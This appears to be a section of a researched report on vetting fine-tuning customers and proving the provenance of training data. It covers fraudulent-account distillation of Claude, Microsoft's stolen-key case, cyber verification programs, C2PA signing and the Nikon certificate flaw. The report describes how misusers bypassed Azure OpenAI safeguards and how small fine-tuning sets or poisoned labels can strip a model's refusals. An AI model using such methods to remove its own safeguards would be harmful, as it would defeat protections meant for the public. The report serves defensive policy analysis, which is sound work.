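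Checks also reject honest people. OpenAI lists blurry or damaged documents, mismatched details and technical faults among the common reasons. Its staff can't override a result, and the company won't explain individual decisions, although rejected customers keep any access they already had. Anthropic allows several attempts and then takes requests for help through a form. A provider that required the check for every fine-tuning job would turn away some legitimate customers, and neither company says how many.

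### Thousands of false accounts at Anthropic

The largest documented cases of false accounts at an AI provider involve copying. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which is a normal technique when the developer has permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission. Using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, they had generated more than 16 million exchanges:

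| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

The companies bought access through resellers, who spread the traffic over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. On average, each of the 24,000 accounts produced fewer than 700 exchanges, which might not look suspicious coming from one busy user.

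Anthropic instead traced the activity by comparing internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the timing of traffic, and by finding accounts that shared payment methods. In DeepSeek's case, it traced the accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes the account networks had exploited most.

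The copying continued in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and another 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Just Security reported that OpenAI had also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

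These cases are weaker evidence against identity checks than they seem from the numbers. Anthropic published the February figures before it began asking users for IDs and selfies, so those accounts can't have beaten that check. The later campaign against Claude overlapped with the check, but Anthropic was then checking only some users. It is unclear whether any of the 5,380 accounts had passed with a forged or borrowed document.

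The copiers needed millions of Claude's answers to train their own models, and did not fine-tune Claude itself on Anthropic's service. They are easier to catch than a malicious fine-tuning customer, who could submit one small file from one account and leave no pattern of coordinated traffic. A limit of one account per person would have hampered the copiers far more than it would hamper such a customer.

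### Stolen keys at Microsoft

An intruder who gets into a verified account can skip the identity check. Programs usually access an AI service with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. The service accepts the key from anyone who sends it. Developers sometimes publish keys by accident, for example when they post code online.

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using stolen customer keys to make illicit content with its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. It found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. In December, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let it seize a website important to the operation.

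Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of the defendants, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. The group built tools to bypass the service's safeguards and resold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* explains that the complaint mentions OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E.

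The same kind of theft could lead to unauthorized fine-tuning, although this case did not involve fine-tuning either. OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning shows how to start a training job with a single request that carries an API key. A thief with a suitable key could submit a dataset in the name of a customer who had passed every check. The customer might find out only from the bill or from an unfamiliar model in the account.

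When OpenAI introduced its check, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that verifying accounts isn't enough, because criminals can take over a machine as it logs in and hijack the credential. She recommended watching for abnormal use of an account. A provider could also ask for a new selfie before each fine-tuning job, which would stop a thief who had only the key. OpenAI's published rules don't include this step. It would inconvenience companies that start training jobs automatically, but a person could approve a handful of jobs a month without much trouble.

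### What a passed check establishes

When a customer passes an identity check, the provider learns who they are. If a customized model later causes harm, the provider can ban that person from opening another account and give their name to the police or a court. Microsoft couldn't identify the people in its case this way because the accounts they used belonged to the victims, and it named the four defendants about seven months after discovering the misuse. The prospect of being identified may also deter some people, but the number is unknown because neither company has published a comparison of misuse by verified and unverified customers.

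The name a provider has checked may belong to the wrong person. It may be the name of someone whose API key was stolen, or of someone who lent their passport and may know little about the job. Even at an honest company, the owner who showed a passport is often not the engineer who uploaded the data. To hold the right person responsible, a provider also needs a record of who started each job.

Verifying a customer's name does not show what the customer plans to do with the model. OpenAI's business verification can include a question about intended use, but a passport can't confirm the answer. Testing the answer falls under know-your-customer rules. The identity check also doesn't show where the training examples came from. An engineer would submit the same ID and selfie whether they wrote the examples or copied them from a former employer.

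## What do know-your-customer rules add to an identity check?

Know-your-customer rules, which come from banking, add checks on who is behind a verified name, what they want, and whether their later behavior matches what they said. Banks need these extra checks because a criminal can open an account with a genuine passport.

### From a bank account to a training job

In the United States, a 2016 Treasury Department rule required banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, along with one person who controls the company. Banks call these people beneficial owners, and their names might not appear on the account. The bank must also understand what the account is for, use that to build a risk profile, and keep watching for activity that doesn't fit the profile.

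Suppose a chemicals distributor asks to fine-tune a model to answer its customers' emails. A provider that followed the banks' procedure would find out who owns the distributor, and might discover that it had already banned the owner. It would then ask what the model is for. The distributor could lie, but the provider can compare the answer with the training data and with how the model is later used. Instructions for making explosives would look out of place in a file of customer emails, and so would questions about explosives once the model is running.

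A risk rating determines how closely a provider examines a customer. For fine-tuning, the rating could depend on the customer, the training method and the base model. The base model probably deserves the most weight, because fine-tuning seems mainly to bring out abilities that a model already has. A provider might let anyone with a checked ID tune a small, old model but require documents and a human review before a customer can tune its strongest one.

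The provider monitors customers for as long as they use the hosted model, so it must keep records that some of them would rather it didn't have. If something goes wrong, the provider can close the account and stop running the customized model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn customers it suspects of breaking the rules, or slow, suspend or end their access. The policy also applies to customers who use Claude models through a cloud company, so it should cover those who fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku at Amazon.

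Removal is weaker than it sounds, though. A customer banned by one provider can apply to another, which may know nothing about the ban.

### Proposals for dangerous capabilities

Google DeepMind proposed a version of these rules for AI in its April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. A developer would first test whether a model could help someone do severe harm. If so, the developer would limit the dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. Most customers don't want those capabilities, so they would not face the checks. But a customer can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, so a developer that tested only the original model could underestimate the risk.

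The chip company NVIDIA also makes AI models and software for customizing them. In its framework for frontier AI risks, it plans measures to stop customers of its NeMo Customizer software from fine-tuning frontier models at will without safeguards. NVIDIA's stated reasons are that customers could train a model on data about dangerous tasks or make it refuse dangerous requests less often. The measures focus on fine-tuning itself more than on who is doing it, but NVIDIA would still need some form of vetting to decide which customers deserve an exception.

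### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The most detailed vetting procedure that an AI company has published may be Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic's models have filters that block many requests about hacking, which also hinders people whose job is to find security weaknesses before criminals do. The program relaxes the filters for customers who show that they do this work. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers.

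| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, responding to incidents | Authorized attacks on an organization's systems, to test them | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
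| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants for the lowest tier first go through Anthropic's usual identity check, then describe their security work. An organization must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, so a password alone won't open an account, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, long-lived keys are no longer allowed. These key rules should help against the kind of theft Microsoft suffered, because a stolen key soon stops working.

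Red Team Access requires evidence that is harder to make up. A company with its own testing team must name the team and its leader, and prove that it runs a real security program, for example with a current security certificate or a program that has for at least 12 months paid outsiders to report flaws. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations needs at least two certified testers, a recent redacted document from its client work, and a business registration at least one year old.

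Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For the top tier, Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant in depth.

A genuine applicant can still fail for reasons that a passport or company register would not reveal. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists these reasons, including the risks that a government could force the organization to hand over its access or that someone could divert the capabilities to another use. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

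Approved customers normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and both people and software review the warnings. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings, so only organizations exempt from data retention can use the program there. Those organizations have gone through a separate approval, but Anthropic can't monitor them as closely.

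Approval covers an organization's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the program for clients needs an additional approval for each service it offers, and clients may normally see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users can write their own prompts to the model. It can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

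None of this vets training data, and the program's page does not mention fine-tuning. Approval loosens the cyber filters but not those for other fields, such as biology. Even approved customers may not attack systems to cause physical damage or extort money.

The program may still help indirectly against malicious fine-tuning. A security tester who keeps running into refusals has an honest reason to want a more permissive model. If the tester can apply for one, they have less reason to train the refusals away, and Anthropic can revoke the permission without retraining anything. A provider that offered both vetted access and fine-tuning could then be more suspicious of a dataset that removes refusals. It is unknown how many honest customers would choose vetted access over fine-tuning.

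### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they are defenders. Organizations fill in a form about themselves and their planned use, then go through checks of ID and basic company information.

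The application relies heavily on a contract. The customer promises OpenAI that its answers are true and that it will report any important change. A false answer counts as a serious breach. Only the customer's own staff may use the access, through accounts and keys that OpenAI has approved, and the customer may not share or sell it without written consent. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. The customer must cover OpenAI's costs if someone else sues over a breach of these terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

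Unlimited liability gives a large company a strong reason to control its staff, but it will do little to deter a shell company, which may have no assets to lose. Anthropic's demand for a year-old registration and evidence of past work seems better suited to dealing with shell companies, though OpenAI can ask for more information at any time. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures won't prevent all misuse.

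The US government's version of the program has narrower terms. Contractors and security vendors may use it only to support approved government work, and may not resell it or build commercial products with it. Neither Anthropic's program nor OpenAI's application mentions fine-tuning, and a company passing OpenAI's application would not have shown where any training examples came from.

### What the law requires

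In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and the rule appears never to have taken effect.

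Even as proposed, the rule fit hosted fine-tuning poorly. It was written for customers who rent computers and do their own training, so it might have covered someone retraining a very large model on rented chips. But a customer who uploads 50 examples to a provider rents no computers, and the provider does the training.

A narrower rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These data centers' operators now have a legal reason to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. The rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to rent the chips it needs to fine-tune an open-weight model, but it does not regulate the training data or its purpose. It is also unlikely to affect small fine-tuning jobs, which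 need little computing power.

The US government became most directly involved in vetting customers in June 2026. Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary framework that let officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). There were about 20, and OpenAI didn't name them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff the government would approve access one customer at a time. On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, the government allowed Anthropic to give its Mythos 5 model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

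Both lists were meant to keep new models away from hackers. They determined who could use the models but set no rules for customizing them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing companies with "no law" and "no process" behind their choices. OpenAI also said that such approval shouldn't become the long-term default. A bank that turns a customer away can point to a published rule, but a company missing from the June lists had no way to learn how it could have qualified.

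Under US law, vetting fine-tuning customers is therefore still mostly the provider's choice. But American companies may not do business with people on the government's sanctions lists, whatever those people want to buy.

### Shell companies and ownership rules

A shell company is a legal entity with little or no business of its own. It has a real registration number and may have a real director, so it can pass a check that compares its details with a government register. People who want to hide can also put a company in someone else's name, or own it through several other companies in different countries. Confirming that such a company exists is of little use to a provider that doesn't know who controls it.

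Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to organizations controlled from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want.

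When Anthropic's updated policy took effect on 12 November 2026, Russian media reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the list of supported countries with the May version and found no change. The rules already excluded people in unsupported places, companies registered there and those companies' employees abroad. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise describes most of its changes as clarifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) summarizes the ownership test as a majority stake or control.

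The mention of control matters because an ownership share is easy to adjust. Someone who would otherwise hold 60% of a company can keep 49% and put the other 11% in a friend's name. A provider can catch this only by investigating who makes the decisions, which takes far more work than reading a share register. The banks' 25% threshold reveals more owners than a 50% one, but it doesn't help when the registered owner is a stand-in.

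Anthropic's enforcement looks uneven from the outside. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), one user described passing a review with a Chinese passport but later losing access. Another passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others kept using Claude after similar checks. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by then.

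Continued monitoring should produce repeated reviews, and Anthropic may have had other evidence, which the users didn't mention. But the rule is about location and ownership, not the nationality that a passport establishes. A Chinese citizen who lives in Canada and works for a Canadian company breaks neither part of it.

### Resellers and OpenAI's approval rule

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it to others. The provider may know the reseller well but know nothing about the people who send the requests. Many resellers are legitimate businesses that let customers switch between several companies' models through one account. Others draw on pools of accounts and can charge just 5% to 30% of the official price, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026). The 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude also reached it through resellers.

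OpenAI now vets these businesses. Its *Usage policies* (2026) require anyone whose service gives third parties direct access to its models to get OpenAI's review and approval first. The rule took effect on 20 November, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved resellers must have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards and must investigate suspected misuse. Resellers must also coordinate enforcement. Huxiu interprets this to mean that a user banned by one reseller should not be able to move to another.

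This requirement is closer to banking practice than anything else OpenAI requires, because it makes the intermediary do part of the vetting. It could be hard on services built around anonymity. Huxiu describes b.ai, a reseller founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which has more than two million users and offers blockchain logins and anonymous payment. Huxiu expects b.ai either to change a great deal or to give up OpenAI's models. It also suggests that OpenAI prefers to keep approved resellers in business because they serve small, risky customers and can help it spot people who copy its models.

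OpenAI once required developers to register their applications with the company, according to the change log in its *Usage policies*. It dropped that requirement in November 2022 and relied on monitoring instead. The new rule brings back advance review, but only for resellers. An application that uses a model for its own features does not need approval.

That exemption may leave a gap for fine-tuning. If a consultancy trains a model on a client's data and builds it into an application for the client, OpenAI would have a record of the consultancy but possibly not of the client who supplied the examples. A provider could close the gap by requiring the consultancy to name the source of the data for each job.

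### Insiders

An employee with access to a vetted company's account can submit a training file in the company's name, without needing a shell company or a reseller. The company will still pass checks on its ownership, registration and past work.

Companies can reduce this risk by limiting who has access. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks and devices that the customer's organization controls, and customers may add only people on the team named in the application. If an organization exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. These measures would not stop a trusted engineer who decides to misuse a fine-tuning job. A fine-tuning provider could require a second employee to approve each training file, as some companies do for large payments, so that an insider would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

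### What tests in other fields have found

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many dishonest applicants get through its vetting program. The best measurements come from fields where researchers have posed as customers.

Businesses that set up companies for other people are supposed to establish who their clients are. To test whether they do, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed more than 3,700 of them in 182 countries for *Global Shell Games*. In nearly half of the replies, the business did not ask for proper proof of identity, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Mentioning the international rules in the email didn't make the businesses more likely to follow them. Company registration is one of the main things an AI provider checks, but the business that set up the company may never have verified its client's identity.

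DNA suppliers are a closer comparison, since they too sell a mostly harmless service that a few customers could use to cause great harm. They are supposed to screen both the order and the customer. In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus that they should have caught. The test doesn't show whether the suppliers failed at vetting customers, screening orders or both, and they may have improved since.

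We can't assume that AI providers would have the same failure rates. An AI provider can monitor how a customer uses the model and switch it off, whereas a DNA supplier loses control of its product once it ships. The two are most alike in their early checks, and an AI provider could measure its own failure rate there by hiring testers to apply under false pretenses and counting how many it approves.

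## Can a customer prove that its data came from an authorized source?

A customer can prove that a named organization signed a particular file and that nobody has changed the file since. If the organization also signed a statement of permission, the customer can prove that too. But cryptography can't show that the organization told the truth, or that its data is safe to train on. Even this limited proof would supplement identity and KYC checks, which cover only the customer.

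### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The proof starts with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Finding another file with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. However, a hash alone doesn't show where a file came from, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new hash for it.

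A digital signature connects the hash to whoever signed it. The source keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that hash with that private key.

The provider also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate authority checks an applicant's identity and issues a certificate that links a key to a name. The provider keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts, and rejects any signature that doesn't lead back to one of them. Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early if the certificate's owner loses control of the private key.

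The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard that already combines these parts for photos and video. Its main component is the manifest, a signed record that contains the file's hash and can describe the file's origin, its edits and the other files used to make it. A provider could ask for a similar record with each training file.

### A hospital signs 5,000 letters

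Suppose the hospital group that wants a model for drafting discharge letters hires a contractor to build it. The hospital exports 5,000 old letters and signs a manifest with these entries:

| Entry | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Contents | A hash of the whole file, and a separate hash of each letter |
| Origin | The hospital's records system, 1 December 2026 |
| Edits | Removed names and addresses |
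| Permitted use | Fine-tuning one model that drafts discharge letters for the hospital's staff |
| Permitted parties | The contractor and one named provider |
| End of permission | 28 February 2027 |

The contractor uploads the letters and the manifest. The provider checks the hospital's signature, traces the certificate to an authority on its trust list, and makes sure the authority hasn't revoked it. It then hashes the letters itself and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. Last, it compares the permitted use, parties and end date with the job the contractor has requested.

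If the contractor changes a drug dose in one letter, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and the provider rejects the job. Because each letter has its own hash, the provider can also tell which one changed. The contractor could put new hashes in the manifest, but then the hospital's signature would no longer be valid, and the contractor can't create a valid one without the hospital's private key.

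Adding 50 letters also changes the hash of the whole file. If a provider relied on the separate hashes instead, the 5,000 originals would all still match, so it would have to check for letters that aren't on the list. It would also have to check for missing ones. Otherwise the contractor could train only on the 50 letters with the worst advice, each with a genuine hash from the hospital. Ten examples can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards, so a provider shouldn't assume that a small selection of authentic data is harmless.

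A lapsed permission is easier to miss. On 1 March 2027, the hashes still match and the signature is still mathematically correct, so the provider's software has to read the permission's end date and refuse the job. The certificate's own expiry date matters less because, under C2PA's rules, content signed while a certificate was valid remains valid after the certificate expires. A time-stamp from an independent service can show when the hospital signed. The hospital might also withdraw its permission before February, and the provider would find out only by asking the hospital or checking a list of withdrawn permissions just before training.

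Somebody has to turn the letters into prompts and responses before training, which changes every hash. The simplest solution is for the hospital to sign the finished training file. Alternatively, the contractor could sign a second manifest that describes the conversion and names the hospital's file as an "ingredient", C2PA's term for a file that went into another. The provider would then have to trust the contractor's work or repeat the conversion and compare the results.

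The signature should cover the labels and the order of the training examples as well as their text, because C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with either. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the hospital would also need to sign the grader. Even then, the provider has proof only about what it received. Showing that the provider trained on this file and nothing else requires other methods.

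### Permission is a separate statement

The hospital's signature on a set of letters doesn't by itself permit anyone to train on them. Hospitals also sign records for other reasons, such as sending them to another clinic, and a contractor could submit those records for training instead. The permission also has to be specific, because if the manifest allowed "AI training" in general, the contractor could reuse the letters for another client's model.

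C2PA manifests can include permissions, but the standard choices are broad. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, describes separate entries for data mining, training generative models and training other kinds of model. Under C2PA's guidance, each entry can be marked as allowed, not allowed or constrained. A hospital that wanted to limit the use of its data to one model until the end of February would have to add its own wording.

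Some statements in a C2PA manifest are "gathered", which means the software copied them from elsewhere and the signer doesn't vouch for them. Permissions for training are commonly gathered, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*. A valid signature on such a manifest shows that nobody has changed the permission since signing, but not that the signer granted it. A provider should therefore insist that the permission be the hospital's own statement. Even then, the hospital's right to give permission depends on its patients and the law.

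### Who may use the finished model

Permission to train on documents also affects who may use the model, because the model can reveal what it learned from them. In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose that a company give someone a fine-tuned model only if that person is entitled to see every document used to train it. Otherwise, an employee outside the personnel department might get confidential pay policies by asking the model, or come across them by accident while using it to draft an email.

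The Microsoft researchers argue that weaker protections can't guarantee secrecy. Deleting names from a pay policy doesn't hide the policy. A filter on the model's answers may detect a card number, but it can't determine whether an answer came from a document that the user isn't allowed to open. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee by limiting the effect of any single record on the model during training. But a company's secrets may be spread over many related records, and protecting them as a group would make the model much less useful.

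Under the rule, a company that trains a model on more documents may have to let fewer people use it. Suppose cardiologists and surgeons can both open letters A and B, but only surgeons can open letter C. Both departments can use a model trained on A and B, but only the surgeons can use one trained on all three letters. If the administrator decides in advance who will use the model, software can select every document that all of those people may open.

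Without such a decision, the software has to search for a good combination. Bhatt and colleagues draw a line between each document and each person or group that may open it. They then look for a biclique, which is a set of documents and a set of people or groups in which everyone may open every document. They prefer the biclique with the most lines. In the hospital example, two letters and two departments give four lines, while three letters and one department give three. No known method finds the best biclique quickly in every large case, so they start from the access lists the company already has. For each list, they collect all the documents that its members can open, then add anyone else who can open them. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning.

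The rule could severely restrict a hospital. If doctors can open only their own patients' records, perhaps nobody is entitled to read all 5,000 letters. The hospital could train a separate model for each department, or remove enough detail from the letters that all its staff would be allowed to read them.

A rule about access also doesn't keep out poisoned data. An employee could put harmful examples in a folder that everybody can open, and the rule would allow training on them. An access list doesn't show whether the data may be used for training, either.

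### Existing tools and how much companies use them

Signed provenance has advanced furthest in photography and video. In May 2026, Canon (2026) began offering a C2PA system for two of its cameras to news organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. C2PA now tests products against its security requirements and publishes a list of those that pass. It also planned to freeze its early trust list on 1 January 2026 in favor of one with stricter rules, and the Content Authenticity Initiative confirms the freeze took effect.

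C2PA's guidance on machine learning extends the method to datasets. A text dataset usually can't hold its own manifest as a photo can, so the manifest goes in a separate file. The manifest for a fine-tuned model can list the base model and the tuning dataset as ingredients. Programmers can create such manifests with an open-source library listed on Lib.rs, but there is little public evidence that companies use them for fine-tuning data.

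A bill of materials is a simpler tool that lists the components of a piece of software. RAND's *Data Provenance* suggests, among other tools, a version for machine learning from a project called CycloneDX. But a list needs a signature to protect against tampering. According to C2PA's guidance, files in version 2.3 of SPDX, a popular format, are unsigned, so an attacker can change both the list and its hashes.

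Companies have made more visible progress with signing models. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a free signing tool in April 2025. It can use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to the developer's existing login, so the developer has no long-lived key to protect. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where anyone can look for suspicious ones.

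NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the signing standard. The signature lets a user confirm that a model is the one its developer published, but doesn't establish where the training data came from. Google described covering datasets as a future goal, and SciPy's *From Model to Trust*, a July 2025 conference talk, presented an extension to do so.

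Official advice goes further than common practice. IC3's *AI Data Security*, issued in May 2025 by security agencies from the United States and its partners, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for AI data. FINOS's *Data Provenance and Source Vetting*, a set of controls for the finance industry, requires explicit approval of each data source and a record of the data's origin, but not a signature.

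No large provider is publicly known to require signed data before fine-tuning. A provider may have privately agreed to stricter terms with a bank or hospital, but none appears to advertise doing so.

A hospital could sign a file today with free software, so cryptography probably isn't the main obstacle. The hospital would also need a provider willing to check the signature, and the provider would need a trust list for hospitals, publishers and other data owners. C2PA warns against borrowing a trust list from another field without checking that it fits. Confirming who owns a website, for example, doesn't establish who may release medical records. A provider with few customers could start by registering each data owner's key itself, as part of its KYC checks.

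### How a valid signature can mislead

Anyone can create a key pair in seconds and make a certificate that calls its owner a hospital. A trust list keeps out such certificates, but if the provider accepts every customer as an authorized source, a signature is only the customer's own claim that the data came from one. C2PA similarly notes that a viewer may have "only the Signer's good word" for the time and place recorded for a photo.

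A thief with the hospital's private key can sign anything in the hospital's name. Once the hospital discovers the theft, the authority can revoke the certificate. C2PA's guidance is to keep trusting what the key signed before it was exposed, but the hospital may not know when that happened. Without independent time-stamps, the thief could also backdate a forged manifest. Revocation doesn't fix a model already trained on forged letters, so the provider should keep the manifest for each job so that it can find and withdraw the affected models.

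Even an honest hospital with a secure key may sign bad data. An intruder might have altered its records before the file was signed, or the letters might contain outdated medical advice. The signature would still be valid because it doesn't depend on whether the data is correct.

Someone can also sign data with a false history. C2PA describes a case in which someone strips the manifest from an old video of civil unrest and signs it as footage of a recent event. A suspicious journalist could look up the video using a fingerprint that survives small changes and find the earlier manifest. This works only if someone stored the original manifest somewhere the journalist can search. Manifests for private medical letters would probably not be stored that way, and rewording a text may be enough to stop its fingerprint from matching.

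False labels are especially troublesome for subliminal learning, where the record of which model produced the data may be the provider's only clue that the data is harmful. If a customer labeled numbers from a misaligned model as coming from a harmless one, and a trusted organization believed the label and signed it, the signature would pass every later check.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

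In 2025, the camera maker Nikon had to withdraw its C2PA certificates after one of its cameras signed false images. Nikon had introduced the signing service on 27 August with new software for its Z6III camera. An outside company issues the certificates, according to *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual. The camera then attaches a signed record to each photo, with details such as the time and the photographer's name.

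About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to misuse the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. Horshack took a file from a second Z6III that had no certificate, used it in a multiple exposure on the certified camera, and got a signed image. Later, Horshack converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's file format and got the camera to sign that too.

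The camera's software accepted an imported picture as part of a new photo and signed the result, so Horshack didn't need to steal a key or break the cryptography. A hospital's export system could fail in the same way. If an insider slipped extra letters into the records system before the export, the hospital would sign them along with the real ones.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. About two weeks later, it emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate all the certificates it had distributed, and that they could no longer use the credentials on their photos as proof of provenance. Photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost their proof. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* published the email, which Horshack also shared with the photography site PetaPixel. Nikon's pages confirm the launch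 and explain how revocation works, but don't appear to include the email.

The withdrawal didn't take effect everywhere at once. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a camera could keep signing photos until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. According to Nikon's manual, an unconnected camera will also still display a revoked certificate as valid. The available verification tools didn't check for revocation by default, so they kept accepting Horshack's images. When Horshack turned the check on, the tools correctly rejected them.

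A fine-tuning provider would have an advantage over Nikon's customers, who had to depend on other people's settings, because it does the verification itself and can check for revocation before every job. Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon updated the Z6III's software again in October, but Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists no fix for the signing fault.

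## Can it be proved that a model was trained on the approved data and nothing else?

A trainer can prove that a fine-tuning run used only the examples in a fixed dataset, at least when the run trains a small adapter. Producing the proof can take about a thousand times as long as the training. Unless the data's owner signed the dataset, the proof doesn't show that the data was approved. Faster methods either prove less or require more trust.

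A provider that runs the training itself can see which file it used, but people outside the company need proof. In the discharge letter example, the hospital may want to know that nobody mixed in other records. A regulator may want to know that a model learned only from licensed data, and a clinic that buys access to the model may want to know both. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights.

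Such a proof, like a signature on the data, offers little protection against a dishonest customer. It is more useful against a trainer who swaps or adds data after someone approves the dataset.

Testing the finished model is a poor way to establish what it was trained on. Membership inference looks for signs that a model has seen a particular record, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that it cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a trainer used the record. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) notes that a related method, which looks for temporary overfitting to recent examples, often misses data that a trainer has secretly added. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proving that a trainer did not use a dataset as an open problem.

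### The statement to prove

The proof starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short value computed from the data. The trainer computes c = Com(D; r) from the dataset D and a secret random number r, then publishes c. Nobody can work out D from c, and the trainer can't later pass off a different dataset as D. A plain hash would also prevent that substitution, but without the secret random number, anyone who guessed D could confirm the guess by hashing it.

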